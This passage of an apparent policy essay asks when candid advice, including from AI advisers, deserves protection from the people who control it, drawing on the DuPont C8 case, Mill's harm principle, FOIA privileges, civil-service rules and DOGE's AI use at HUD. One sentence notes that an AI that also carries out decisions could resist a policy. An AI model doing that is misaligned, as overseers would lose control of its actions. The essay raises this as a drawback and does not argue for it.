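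The principal's share of the loss matters as well. The table keeps the same gain and loss and changes only the share.

| Principal's share of the loss | Risk above which a warning stops the plan | Harmful plans that go ahead despite a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | None |
| 50% | 2% | Those with a risk of 1% to 2% |
| 10% | 10% | Those with a risk of 1% to 10% |
| 1% | No risk short of certainty | All of them |

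In general, a warning can stop a plan only if s, the principal's share of the loss, is greater than G/L, the ratio of the principal's gain to the total loss. This is a problem for the argument because, as more of the loss falls on other people, they have more to complain about but candor can do less to protect them.

Real decision-makers are usually not so selfish. If the principal counts each dollar that others lose as 15 cents of its own, its effective share rises from 10% to 23.5% (0.1 + 0.15 × 0.9), and it will reject any plan with a risk above about 4.3%. A warning of a 5% risk now stops the plan. Even modest concern for others can therefore make candor useful, provided the adviser explains how the plan would affect them as well as the principal.

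### What DuPont knew about C8

Companies rarely reveal how they weighed harm to others, but litigation against the American chemical company DuPont exposed thousands of its internal documents. Shapira and Zingales used them in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (2026) to reconstruct a decision about PFOA, a chemical that DuPont called C8 and used to make Teflon.

By 1984 DuPont knew that C8 was toxic, did not break down in the environment and accumulated in human blood. It then found C8 in tap water near its plant in West Virginia. In May the heads of nine business units met the company's chief toxicologist and other scientific and legal staff. They could stop using C8, keep using it and incinerate the waste, or keep using it without incinerating the waste. They chose the third option, and DuPont later more than doubled production.

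Shapira and Zingales estimate that the incinerator would have cost DuPont $18.8 million in 1984 terms, including decades of operation. Going without it imposed health costs of $369 million, a net loss to society of about $350 million. The true loss was probably higher, because the health figure covers only six diseases among the 70,000 people living nearest the plant and leaves out environmental damage.

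DuPont's shareholders may nevertheless have come out ahead. The company eventually paid more than $1 billion in penalties and settlements, but mostly decades later. Discounted at the interest rates of the time, those payments were worth only about $100 million when DuPont made its decision in 1984. A company that cared only about its shareholders would therefore have bought the incinerator only if it put the chance of being caught above 19%. Shapira and Zingales cannot establish what chance the executives assumed, but they argue that it was lower, because DuPont's exposure depended on four unlikely events. These included a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies taking a farming family's case, and a new legal doctrine in West Virginia that let people recover the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. Even if each event had a 50% chance of happening, the chance of all four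 happening would have been only about 6%.

That calculation probably understates the risk DuPont ran, because another lawyer or lawsuit could have exposed the company. The industry's record is better evidence that companies had been getting away with not reporting risks. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered chemical companies a limited amnesty for reporting risks late, and received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined.

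If the executives did put the chance at 6%, DuPont's expected penalty was about $6 million, less than 2% of the health costs. The saving from skipping the incinerator was about 5% of those costs. DuPont's expected share of the health costs was thus smaller than G/L, so even the most candid forecast of illness would not have given a purely selfish company a reason to buy the incinerator.

The executives understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop using C8, and they overruled them to protect a very profitable business. This fits the case in which a warning changes nothing. But candor also failed. The memo recording the meeting left out key details and reported a consensus that C8 posed no health hazard at low levels of long-term exposure. Knowledge stayed in separate parts of the company, and the lawyer who later questioned the chief executive concluded that the executive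 seemingly had not known the worst. Shapira and Zingales found no clear evidence that DuPont's leaders consciously decided to hurt anyone.

An AI adviser with access to every department's files could have told the board what the toxicologists knew, including that two of seven babies born to women who worked with C8 had eye and nostril defects. Directors who cared about the neighbors might then have spent the $19 million. But the company responded to those births by moving its female workers away from C8, without alerting the public authorities or the people living nearby. The directors also had little to fear personally, since 19 of the 29 who served in 1984 had died or retired by 2003, when the press took a serious interest.

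In 1991, DuPont's scientists asked for money to study the effects of C8 further, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". A company lawyer held workshops on how to avoid leaving a paper trail. A firm that expects candid findings to end up in court may be better off not producing any.

The truth came out because an employee of 3M, DuPont's supplier, reported concerns to the regulator. 3M then announced that it would stop making the chemical, and the farmers' lawyer connected the announcement with DuPont. Shapira and Zingales conclude that internal warnings can work when the company is losing money, as with theft by employees, but are less effective when it profits from the problem. Information that left the company helped the victims, whereas an adviser can be candid in private without the victims learning anything.

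### Better-informed wrongdoers

Candid advice could have made DuPont's conduct worse. An executive in 1984 who was leaning toward the incinerator out of fear of lawsuits might have asked an AI adviser how likely the company was to be caught. If the honest answer was well under 19%, the executive would have had a reason to drop the incinerator.

Kaplow and Shavell (1992), in *Private versus Socially Optimal Provision of Ex Ante Legal Advice*, asked whether people considering a risky act buy more legal advice about their liability than is best for society. If courts will determine liability correctly, people buy the right amount under strict liability, where they pay for any harm they cause, but too much under a negligence rule, where they pay only if they were careless. If the advice instead identifies errors that courts will probably make, people buy too much under both rules, because a company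 gains from learning that a court will wrongly let it off but society doesn't.

Kaplow and Shavell (1990), in *Legal Advice About Acts Already Committed*, point out that advice given after an act tends to lower the penalties people expect and so may encourage such acts. They add that this is not necessarily bad for society, partly because the state may be able to raise penalties to compensate.

People who may be harmed therefore have an interest in candid advice about the harm, but not about escaping punishment for it. A law could in principle protect the first kind of advice and leave the second to the owner, but in practice the two overlap. A forecast of how many people will fall ill, for example, is also a forecast of how many may sue.

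The objection is more serious when the wrongdoer is a dictator. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI may leave autocrats worse informed. Autocracies suppress the elections, press and protest that help democracies learn about their mistakes, and rely instead on numbers that officials have reason to falsify. During China's campaign against rural poverty, for example, some officials moved poor people into urban apartments to improve the statistics. An AI system trained on such data, and built to pursue the leader's aims, will present the leader's own prejudices as facts. The essay appeared before ChatGPT and is mostly about systems that sort data and make predictions, but the mechanism is the same when an owner chooses an AI adviser's documents and rewards its answers.

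Farrell and colleagues argue that democracies should not welcome this blindness, because deluded autocrats can cause humanitarian catastrophes and wars. China's famine of 1959 to 1961 killed about 30 million people, and provincial officials helped hide it by not reporting accurate figures. Truthful reports might have saved many of those people, if the leadership had been willing to act.

Later work partly supports the claim that AI will not cure this blindness. A paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) argues that repressed citizens change their behavior, so the data that AI learns from contains less useful information. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) argues that any system for predicting threats needs a threshold. A government that sets it low punishes harmless people and provokes a backlash, while one that sets it high misses real threats.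 On this account, China swings between the two.

Other researchers expect AI to strengthen dictators. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems for surveillance and information control already amplify authoritarian power. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships*, the political scientist Rory Truex accepts that AI could spare a government from relying on human watchers whose incentives differ from its own, but doubts that this is the full story. Enforcement still takes people, and *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) notes that a regime's henchmen can shirk, defect or disobey however much the regime can see.

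*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models why dictators get bad advice, which helps show who would gain if they got better advice. In the model, a ruler chooses how competent an adviser to appoint. A competent adviser can tell when the regime is vulnerable, and therefore when it would be advantageous to mislead the ruler and join the opposition. A ruler who has repressed opponents can expect harsh treatment after losing power, so loyalty becomes more important than competence. Such a ruler appoints advisers who know too little to betray anyone or to prevent a disastrous decision.

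An AI adviser cannot hope for a post in the next government, so a dictator could get competent advice from it without that particular risk of betrayal, though the people who control the system could still use it against him. If such an adviser had convinced Putin that the invasion of Ukraine would go badly, Ukrainians would have gained enormously. But he might instead have asked it for a better invasion plan. The same adviser could also tell him which Russians were about to organize against him. According to *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025), heavy repression hides a dictator's true popularity from both the dictator and the opposition. A candid adviser who reported only to the dictator would remove his uncertainty but leave the opposition's in place.

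Harm to others is therefore a poor reason to protect all candid advice to dictators. It might justify protecting advice about the human cost of a war or a famine, but nobody inside a dictatorship could impose this protection against the dictator's wishes.

### Foreigners and future people

Democratic governments also harm people who cannot vote them out. Egorov and Sonin observe that dictatorships started nearly all wars since 1945, but name the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as a prominent exception. The decision to invade relied partly on drastic underestimates of the cost of the later civil war and of American spending on reconstruction. The war caused massive humanitarian harm to Iraqis but did not threaten stability in the United States.

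Better advice about American losses might have stopped the invasion, because the president answered to the people who would suffer them. Advice about Iraqi deaths, however good, would have mattered only as far as the president, Congress or American voters cared about them. Many did care, so such advice could have had some effect. Otherwise, candor in Washington could have protected Iraqis only where their losses happened to coincide with American ones.

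Future people are in a weaker position still, since they cannot vote, sue or retaliate. Suppose a minister can save $10 million by approving a toxic waste store that will probably leak in 2150. No current official or voter will pay for the leak. Many people care at least about their grandchildren, so a candid forecast might still persuade the minister to reject the store. But a minister who doesn't care about future people will approve it whatever the adviser forecasts.

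Foreigners and future people thus have some of the strongest complaints about harm and often the least to gain from candid advice given in private. The override would also be hard to impose, because neither group has a legislature that can bind the government concerned. It would have to come from a treaty or from that government's own citizens. If those citizens care enough to impose it, they probably care enough to object to the harmful decision directly, provided somebody tells them about it.

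### Whether bad advice is close enough to the harm

Even if candor would prevent some harm, the state needs a justification for interfering with an adviser. The best-known limit on such interference is John Stuart Mill's principle in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others, never merely for the person's own good. On this principle, the state may not protect leaders from flattery merely for their own sake, but it may act when the flattery endangers other people.

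Defenders of owner control can reply that advice harms nobody by itself, because the principal can ignore it, check it or ask someone else before acting. If a minister approves an unsafe dam, the state can punish the minister or block the dam. Interfering with the minister's private conversations would also affect many decisions that would never have hurt anybody. If contributing to a bad decision were enough to justify interference, the state could also regulate the minister's sleep and choice of friends.

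Mill gives this reply some support. He thought people must be free to advise anything that others are free to do, except perhaps when the adviser profits from the advice. But he also thought the state could sometimes interfere even when the harm depended on someone else's choice. He would have allowed the press to claim that corn dealers starve the poor, but would have let the state punish anyone who said so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. He also accepted that the state could require shops selling poisons to record who bought them and why. Most buyers had innocent purposes, but the record would hardly hinder them and would help to detect the guilty.

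Another of Mill's examples fits public officials better. He opposed punishing people simply for being drunk, but said a soldier or police officer who is drunk on duty deserves punishment. Because they have a duty to others, their private weakness becomes a definite risk to the public. A minister who disables a warning system that other people's safety depends on is in a similar position, unlike one who merely enjoys praise from a chatbot at home.

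The distance between advice and harm still matters, because every step between them lowers the expected benefit of a protection. Suppose a protection changes the advice in one decision in ten, the changed advice stops the plan one time in five, and one in five of the stopped plans would have caused a disaster. The protection then prevents a disaster in one decision in 250. If the disaster would cost other people $10 billion, the protection is worth $40 million per decision to them, before subtracting anything they would have gained from the stopped plans. If it would cost them $10 million, the protection is worth only $40,000. Remoteness is therefore a good objection to protecting advice on ordinary decisions, but a weak one when a single decision can cause a catastrophe.

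### Liability and taxes

A more direct way to deal with costs that fall on others is to make the principal pay them. In the model, liability for all harm raises s to 1. A principal who learns that the risk is 5% then expects to pay $50 million for a gain of $10 million, and drops the plan. A principal who wrongly fears a risk of 12% still drops the plan after learning the truth. A warning that the risk is 20% is now worth $190 million to the principal, the same as it is worth to society. A principal who is liable for all harm therefore has a strong reason to want candid advice, and the public doesn't need to force it on anyone.

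A tax can achieve the same result in advance. At a risk of 5%, the state would charge $45 million for going ahead, the plan's average cost to other people. But the state must know the risk to set the tax, and the company often knows much more about it. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 exempted chemicals already in use, including C8, from testing requirements unless the EPA had evidence of substantial risk. Most of that evidence was in the companies' own files. Liability requires less foresight because a court can wait until the harm occurs, but somebody must then trace the harm to its cause.

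Where liability and taxes work, they reduce costs that fall on others better than protected candor does, because they also deter people who know what harm they are doing. Where they fail, lawmakers can sometimes fix them. Shapira and Zingales calculate that if DuPont had faced its penalties ten years sooner, their value in 1984 would have been $255 million rather than $100 million. Leaving out the incinerator would then have paid only if the chance of being caught was below 7.4%. Shapira and Zingales doubt that larger penalties alone would help as much, because larger penalties also give a company more reason to hide what it knows.

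Protecting candor can help here because liability can make ignorance attractive. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) shows that when insurance is available, information about a risk can have negative value to the party liable for an accident. The information helps that party avoid accidents, but it may also reveal an unusually high risk and so raise its premiums. A firm in that position may prefer an AI adviser that never mentions the danger. A rule against instructing the adviser to keep quiet about harm to outsiders would remove one way of staying ignorant, though the firm could still avoid asking or withhold the relevant files.

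Insolvency is a second weakness of liability, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. If the company in the model is worth $50 million, it can bear at most 5% of the $1,000 million loss, even if it is liable for all of it. It will go ahead with any plan it believes has a risk below 20%. Candid advice that puts the risk below that level won't stop the plan, but candid advice can still stop a plan with a risk of 30% that the company had thought safe, saving society $290 million on average. Requiring the company to carry insurance would do more, if an insurer would cover so large a loss and price it accurately.

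Governments often escape liability. In *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that presidents cannot be sued for damages over their official acts, and foreign states usually have immunity for acts of war. Payment also cannot undo an irreversible loss, such as a death or the extinction of a species. Good advice has the advantage of coming before the decision, when the harm can still be prevented.

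The case for protected candor on this ground is therefore strongest for decisions such as starting a war. Nobody can tax the decision or sue the president over it, and compensation does not bring back the dead. A president also loses soldiers, votes and a place in history if the war goes badly, so a warning has a real chance of changing the decision. But if nearly all the expected deaths are foreign and neither the president nor the voters mind, an adviser's accurate count of them will not stop the war.

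## Testing the claim from democratic accountability

Voters who don't mind foreign deaths can still object if their president arranged not to be told what a war would do, because the power to start it belongs to the voters. Their objection is about democratic accountability rather than harm, so it holds even if the war goes well.

Officials hold power on citizens' behalf, much as a trustee manages someone else's money. The advice they receive through their office exists to help them use that power well, and citizens pay for it. On this argument, the advice belongs partly to the public, and a leader who distorts it for personal comfort resembles a trustee who tells the accountant to leave out the losses. It is doubtful, though, that partial public ownership justifies overriding the leader's control of the adviser. The army also belongs to the public, yet citizens elect someone to command it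 instead of directing it themselves. Justifying an override requires showing why citizens can't leave control of the adviser to the person they elected.

### When nobody warned the leader

Control of an adviser can help a leader escape blame. In 1987 John Poindexter, formerly Ronald Reagan's national security adviser, told Congress that he had approved sending profits from secret arms sales to Nicaraguan rebels and had kept this from Reagan to give him deniability. Poindexter had to keep the secret and take the blame himself. The owner of an AI adviser could create the same ignorance by instructing it to always leave a topic out.

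Suppose there are as many careful leaders as reckless ones, and each faces 100 bad plans that would visibly fail if carried out. A candid adviser warns each leader against 80 of them. A careful leader drops those 80 and goes ahead with the other 20, while a reckless leader goes ahead with all 100. An inquiry that can read the advice afterwards will find that the reckless leader was warned before 80 of the failures. Each kind of leader has 20 failures without a warning, so a leader who truthfully says "nobody warned me" after a failure has a 50% chance of being careful.

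If leaders can silence their advisers, the reckless ones will, and all 100 of their failures will come without a warning. A leader who says "nobody warned me" will still be telling the truth, but will now have only a 17% chance of being careful, because careful leaders account for 20 of the 120 failures that came without a warning. Voters will no longer be able to tell careful leaders from reckless ones, and will blame careful leaders unfairly. A careful leader therefore has a reason to accept a limit on control of the adviser.

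The claim from democratic accountability holds only if somebody outside the leader's circle eventually sees the advice. The law has protected candor in two main ways. One is to keep advice secret from outsiders, which is in tension with this condition. The other is to make advisers independent by limiting what the recipient can do to them.

### Secrecy and the fear of exposure

In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), a special prosecutor wanted tapes of President Nixon's conversations for the trial of his former aides over the Watergate cover-up. Nixon claimed an absolute right to withhold them. The Supreme Court agreed that presidents have a privilege of confidentiality, and based it on "the public interest in candid, objective, and even blunt or harsh opinions". It reasoned that people who expect their remarks to become public may soften them to protect their own interests. But the Court unanimously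 ordered Nixon to hand over the tapes, because a criminal trial needed that specific evidence and he had offered only a general interest in confidentiality. The justices doubted that advisers would be less candid because a criminal trial might, on rare occasions, require disclosure of their conversations. Nixon announced his resignation about two weeks later.

The case is a good precedent for saying that candor serves the public's interest as well as the president's. It gives little support for an override, because the privilege belongs to the president and does not protect an adviser whom the president wants to punish for being blunt.

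Ordinary agencies rely on the deliberative process privilege, which lets them withhold documents that officials wrote before a decision as part of making it. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to request government records, includes this privilege in Exemption 5. A federal appeals court gave three reasons for the privilege in *Coastal States Gas v. Department of Energy* (1980): subordinates should feel free to give their opinions, the public should not learn of policies prematurely, and drafts should not mislead people about why an agency made a decision. Since 2016, an agency must also reasonably foresee harm from disclosure to withhold a document, and the privilege expires after 25 years.

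The privilege covers facts only when officials cannot separate them from opinions. Judge Tanya Chutkan applied this rule in May 2026, according to Law360's *DHS Can Withhold Some Border Search Records, Judge Says* (2026). She let the Department of Homeland Security withhold parts of an assessment of searches of travelers' phones and laptops, but found that the border agency had not justified withholding a factual spreadsheet about the travelers.

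Some evidence suggests that exposure makes people less blunt. In 1993, members of the committee that sets US interest rates learned that the Federal Reserve had kept transcripts of their meetings and would publish them after five years. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found that members then became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) also found more conformity, but it found that newer members came better prepared and concluded that this gain probably outweighed the loss. Secrecy seems to make human advisers more candid, but also to reduce their effort somewhat.

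### Independence and what it achieves

Secrecy does not protect advisers from the person who hears their advice, who is also the person best placed to punish them. In their 1854 report, Northcote and Trevelyan blamed patronage for the weakness of Britain's civil service and proposed examinations for entry and promotion on merit. In the United States, Congress passed the Pendleton Act in 1883, after a disappointed office-seeker shot President James Garfield in 1881. The act introduced examinations for about a tenth of federal jobs and barred managers from firing those employees for refusing to do political work. Later laws allowed removal only for good cause, and in 1978 the Civil Service Reform Act set up the Merit Systems Protection Board to hear appeals.

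In *Testing Pendleton's Premise*, the political scientist David Lewis (2007) compared federal programs using ratings from George W. Bush's own budget office. Programs under political appointees got lower management ratings than those under career officials, although the appointees were better educated and had more varied experience. Long experience in the same bureau, which the career officials had, was associated with good ratings. Gallo and Lewis (2012), in *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance*, found that appointees who came from campaigns or party work did worse than other appointees. However, presidents may send appointees to programs already in trouble, and statistical controls cannot fully rule that out.

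*Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) comes closer to an experiment. It compares Brazilian towns where the mayor's party narrowly lost an election with towns where it narrowly won. A change of party brought more turnover of school staff, and pupils' test scores fell by 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations.

Independence also has drawbacks. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, matched US federal personnel records with voter registrations. When a procurement officer's party did not hold the presidency, cost overruns on the officer's contracts were about 8% higher. They think the most likely explanation is that officers have lower morale and work less hard under a government they dislike.

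These studies measure management, schooling and purchasing, not advice. The mechanisms they point to are also specific to humans. An AI adviser has no morale to lose, and a government that replaces one can keep the old adviser's files. The evidence is a good reason to protect career officials, but we can infer little from it about whether protecting an AI adviser would improve a government's performance.

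### Civil service protection in the United States today

The United States is weakening the independence of its senior officials. In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) issued a final rule on Schedule Policy/Career, a category for career staff whose jobs influence policy. About 94% of the comments on the proposal opposed it, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026). OPM had estimated that the category would cover 50,000 people. On June 3 President Trump moved about 8,000 employees into it, and they lost the right to appeal suspensions, demotions and dismissals to the Merit Systems Protection Board.

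The White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, the order that made the transfers, gives the administration's reasons. Trump argues that the power to dismiss such staff for misconduct or poor performance is "essential to protecting democratic self-government". He cites figures showing that barely two-fifths of federal supervisors think they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and only a quarter for serious underperformance. Agencies must still fill the posts on merit, not political affiliation.

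The law professor Nick Bednar, one of the critics, warns in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) of a return to the spoils system of the 19th century. He counts more than 4,800 positions on the list, including epidemiologists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and 137 positions at the White House budget office, which has 518 employees. Trump's 2025 order also allowed the removal of staff who fail to "faithfully implement administration policies". In a lawsuit, Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026) argues that Trump is relying on an exception that Congress meant for political appointees, not career staff.

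The supervisors' complaint is serious, because an official nobody can remove may give bad advice for decades. But the appeal distinguished a dismissal for bad work from one for unwelcome advice. Without it, staff must trust their superiors to make that distinction. The order also requires agencies to set up a separate bonus pool for these officials. If superiors judge advice by comparing it with their own opinions, as in Prendergast's theory of yes-men, the bonuses will reward agreement as well as effort.

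In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a case about a member of the Federal Trade Commission, the Supreme Court held that the president must be able to remove his "subordinates". *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) describes effects beyond the commission. The president can now dismiss members of the appeals board at will, and the board no longer calls itself independent. Its two remaining members have ruled that they can't hear an appeal from anyone whom an agency can characterize as an inferior officer, meaning an official with significant legal authority who works under a more senior one.

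Some lower courts have resisted. In July a judge in Virginia upheld the protection of a senior finance official at the federal disaster agency. On October 26 Judge Jesse Furman ruled that the Justice Department had unlawfully fired Maurene Comey, a prosecutor with "outstanding" reviews whose father is an enemy of the president. The department says it will appeal, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Rules Trump DOJ Unlawfully Fired Maurene Comey*. A full federal appeals court has agreed to hear another challenge to such firings, a step Wagner (2026) describes as unusual in *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*. The law will probably stay unsettled until the Supreme Court takes up one of these cases.

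Control over hiring matters too. Until September 2026, applicants for many federal jobs had to answer an essay question about how they would advance Trump's policies. Raymond reports in *US judge blocks Trump administration's 'loyalty' question for job applicants* that would-be crane operators were among them. A judge blocked the question as a probable violation of free speech, and OPM replaced it. An owner can select a loyal AI adviser without such a question, by testing several models on past decisions and buying the one that agrees with those decisions most often.

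### What carries over to a machine

An AI adviser has no reputation to protect, so the first reason for secrecy mostly disappears. It may return if newspapers can print everything a model tells a minister, because the supplier might then train the model to be bland on any subject that could embarrass the company. The other two reasons, preventing premature disclosure and preventing confusion about the real grounds for a decision, apply equally to AI and human drafts.

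The person asking for advice also has reason to fear disclosure. In *Nixon*, the Court wanted presidents as well as their assistants to be free to explore alternatives. Suppose a finance minister asks an AI adviser what would happen if the country left its currency union. If the question became public that afternoon, savers might empty the banks. A minister who expects publication won't ask, however candid the adviser would be. A delay of several years, as with the Federal Reserve's transcripts, would remove most of that danger and still let voters learn what the minister knew.

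A machine has no use for job security, but tenure also protects an adviser's independence by keeping the recipient of unwelcome advice from reshaping its source. The equivalent for a machine would be a limit on changing its instructions, documents or training because its advice was unwelcome. That limit would still depend on people to notice improper instructions and object to them, and officials whom the leader can fire at will are less likely to do so. Weakening the civil service therefore also makes an AI adviser's candor harder to protect.

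### The housing department's prompts

In 2025, staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative, brought AI to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) to find rules to abolish. The nonprofit legal group Democracy Forward requested the records. Elliott (2026) reported in *DOGE Used AI for Housing Policy. The Government Won't Say How*, published by the magazine WIRED, that HUD withheld more than 100 documents. HUD cited Exemption 5 for nearly all of them, sometimes giving reasons such as "draft of AI prompt" and "deliberative AI input". For one document, it also invoked the presidential communications privilege.

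John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told WIRED that FOIA has no AI exemption and that computers "are not entitled to candor". Mark Fagan, who teaches at the Harvard Kennedy School, thought officials should generally disclose such uses of AI, but compared some of them to a web search, which nobody reports. He saw much of the exchange as deliberative because working through a problem often takes several prompts. Lauren Harper of the Freedom of the Press Foundation points out that agencies may release deliberative documents that the law lets them withhold. Harper fears that HUD's reasoning would let agencies hide nearly every policy, since AI may soon be involved in almost all of them.

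Davisson's argument is persuasive for the machine's answers, and Fagan's for some of the questions officials ask it. An official who tries out a half-formed idea on a chatbot is deliberating much as they would with a colleague. But a prompt that a tool applies to every regulation looks more like a working rule than a passing thought, and courts have long made agencies disclose the working rules they actually apply, however informal. No court appears to have ruled on HUD's claim yet.

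The documents that HUD did release show why the instructions matter. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD* describes a tool that would recommend keeping, deleting or partly deleting each rule. Lawyers would review the recommendations and agency staff would decide. But DOGE told those staff to treat elimination as "the default case" and required anyone who disagreed to explain why. It is unclear whether the tool received the same direction. If it did, staff who thought they were checking an independent analysis were applying their superiors' preference to recommendations already based on it. DOGE also claimed that analyzing and reviewing more than 100,000 public comments would take 2.4 hours. Nobody could read more than a small fraction of them in that time, so whoever wrote the prompts would have more influence than the people who signed the decision.

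Chat logs can also reveal an official's motives. In 2025 two DOGE staffers gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The government then canceled more than 1,400 grants. In May 2026 a federal court found the cancellations unconstitutional, partly because the exchanges made the motive plain. The government said that ChatGPT's answers had only provided context. Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, notes that evidence this blunt is extremely rare in constitutional cases. Officials who know about the case may write more careful prompts, which may leave future courts with less evidence. But this chilling effect would partly deter unlawful requests, which the public has no interest in encouraging.

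A request for records also fails if nobody kept them. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, a prompt or answer is likely to be a federal record if an agency saves it in its own system and uses it for official business, while AI results that nobody uses are likely not records. An official who repeats a question until the answer suits may therefore be free to discard the earlier answers, which are the best evidence that the official was looking for agreement. Commercial products such as ChatGPT and Gemini are not records either, unless an agency modifies them significantly, so an agency need not preserve the version that gave the advice. Each agency decides what counts as a record. These rules are sensible for ordinary research, because keeping every query would bury the important ones, but they leave out most of what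 an inquiry into advice to a head of government would need.

Some of the next disputes concern more senior people. In September 2026 a nonprofit news organization sued the Pentagon for records of how senior military officials use generative AI, according to Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership's Records* (2026).

### The leader's mandate

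Voters choose a leader and leave the choice of advisers to that leader. Anything that stops the leader from correcting an adviser weakens the voters' choice, which is why Trump presents at-will removal as a democratic reform. Civil servants sometimes slow policies they dislike, leak them or describe only the options they prefer. An AI adviser adds a further problem, because somebody has already trained it to emphasise some considerations over others. If a law barred anyone from retraining it, unelected engineers, or a government that voters had since removed, would keep influencing ministers' briefings.

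Legislators also have a mandate, which partly answers the objection. Voters elect the legislature that would pass an override, as they elected the Congress that passed the Civil Service Reform Act, and a later majority can repeal such a law. The objection is much stronger against a protection that a supplier or regulator imposes on its own authority.

An AI that only advises is also less able than an official to obstruct a policy. It can't stall a permit or brief a newspaper, and the leader can still overrule it or ask someone else. This advantage disappears if the AI also carries out decisions, because it could then resist a policy as well as criticize it.

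No adviser can report everything, and choosing what to mention requires a view of what matters. A president who won office by promising to cut regulation may properly tell an AI adviser to look for rules to abolish and to put the savings first. The same mandate gives no reason to tell it to leave out how many tenants a fire-safety rule protects, because people who voted for fewer rules did not ask for the president to be less informed about them. The mandate therefore supports instructions about the government's aims much more strongly than instructions to hide the effects of its choices. Some instructions, such as "keep objections short", fall between the two, and only testing could show their effect.

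Some voters may want a leader who ignores experts and trusts instinct. They are entitled to elect one, and that leader may ignore the advice. But the leader also answers to citizens who voted the other way, and to everyone at the next election. The voters who elected the leader cannot waive other people's claim to find out what the leader knew.

### Dominant firms

Chief executives get their power from shareholders, not citizens, so the first step of the argument seems to fail for firms. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has done the most to challenge that view. In *Private Government* (2017), she argues that government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish disobedience. By this definition, most workplaces are governments, and she calls them private because workers have no say in how their bosses rule. Her examples include poultry workers whose employer kept them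 from using the bathroom. She compares such firms to communist dictatorships.

The economist Tyler Cowen replies in the same book that workers can leave, and that competition for them makes most employers treat them decently. Anderson answers that Mussolini was still a dictator even though Italians could emigrate. The comparison is exaggerated, since changing jobs is usually much easier than changing countries, but it is apt for workers who have only one large employer within reach.

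Even if Anderson is right, her argument gives a claim to employees, not to the public. It also applies to firms with power over their workers, which need not be the firms that dominate their markets. A search company may dominate its market and still compete hard for engineers, while a meatpacker with a small market share may be the only big employer in town. Anderson's remedies include giving workers a voice in management, as in Germany, where they elect half of the supervisory board in companies with more than 2,000 employees. If an AI advised that board, the workers' representatives would be among its principals and could demand candor as principals, without any override.

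Sellers in an app store are more like citizens. The store's owner sets rules for them, judges disputes and can remove them, and they may have nowhere else to sell. They have a good case for fair rules, explained decisions and appeals. That does not make the chief executive's private advice partly theirs, because they never gave the company its power and have no vote that requires them to know what the chief executive knew.

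The claim from democratic accountability does apply to a firm that exercises public power, such as one that runs a prison or decides who gets welfare benefits under a government contract. Citizens gave that power to the state, and the state remains accountable for it even when it hires a firm to use it. The claim then covers advice about the prison or the benefits, but not advice about the rest of the company's business.

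### States without elections

Many philosophers would say that unelected rulers owe their subjects an account of how they use their power. If so, their subjects have at least as strong a moral claim to an honest adviser as voters do. But these subjects have no legislature that could impose an override and no election in which to act on what they learned. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, voters do not choose the Cabinet that the government's AI advisers serve.

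Some autocracies have created independent advisers anyway. Imperial China gave certain officials a duty to criticize the emperor, and good emperors sometimes listened. But the emperor could withdraw any protection these critics had. In 1566 the official Hai Rui went to prison for a memorial accusing the Jiajing Emperor of neglecting his duties, and was released only after the emperor died. A modern autocrat could give an AI adviser a similar duty and might benefit from it, but the autocrat's subjects could not enforce it.

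## Testing the claim from systemic importance

Most private firms owe citizens no account of what their leaders knew, but some can do enormous damage if they fail. When a bank collapses, its customers may be unable to pay their staff, depositors at similar banks become frightened, and healthy companies lose credit. The internal warnings of a systemically important institution therefore protect people outside it too. On this argument, its leaders are not entitled to suppress those warnings just because they dislike hearing them.

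Systemic importance is a special case of harm to others in which candor is more useful. DuPont profited from the harm it did, so a warning gave it little reason to stop. When a bank fails, its shareholders lose their money and its managers lose their jobs, so they have a strong reason to heed a warning. They still bear only part of the loss, because shareholders can't lose more than they invested. The argument therefore works best for advice about the institution's own survival, and gives the public no claim to candid advice on matters that don't affect it, such as a bank's branding.

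### What the law requires of banks

Banking law already limits how a firm may treat one of its advisers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), a US bank holding company with at least $100 billion in assets must have an independent committee of directors that deals only with risk. The committee must hear from the company's chief risk officer at least quarterly. Companies with at least $50 billion in assets must pay the risk officer in a way consistent with an objective assessment of risk. The officer must report directly to both the committee and the chief executive, so a chief executive who dislikes the officer's conclusions can't keep them from the directors.

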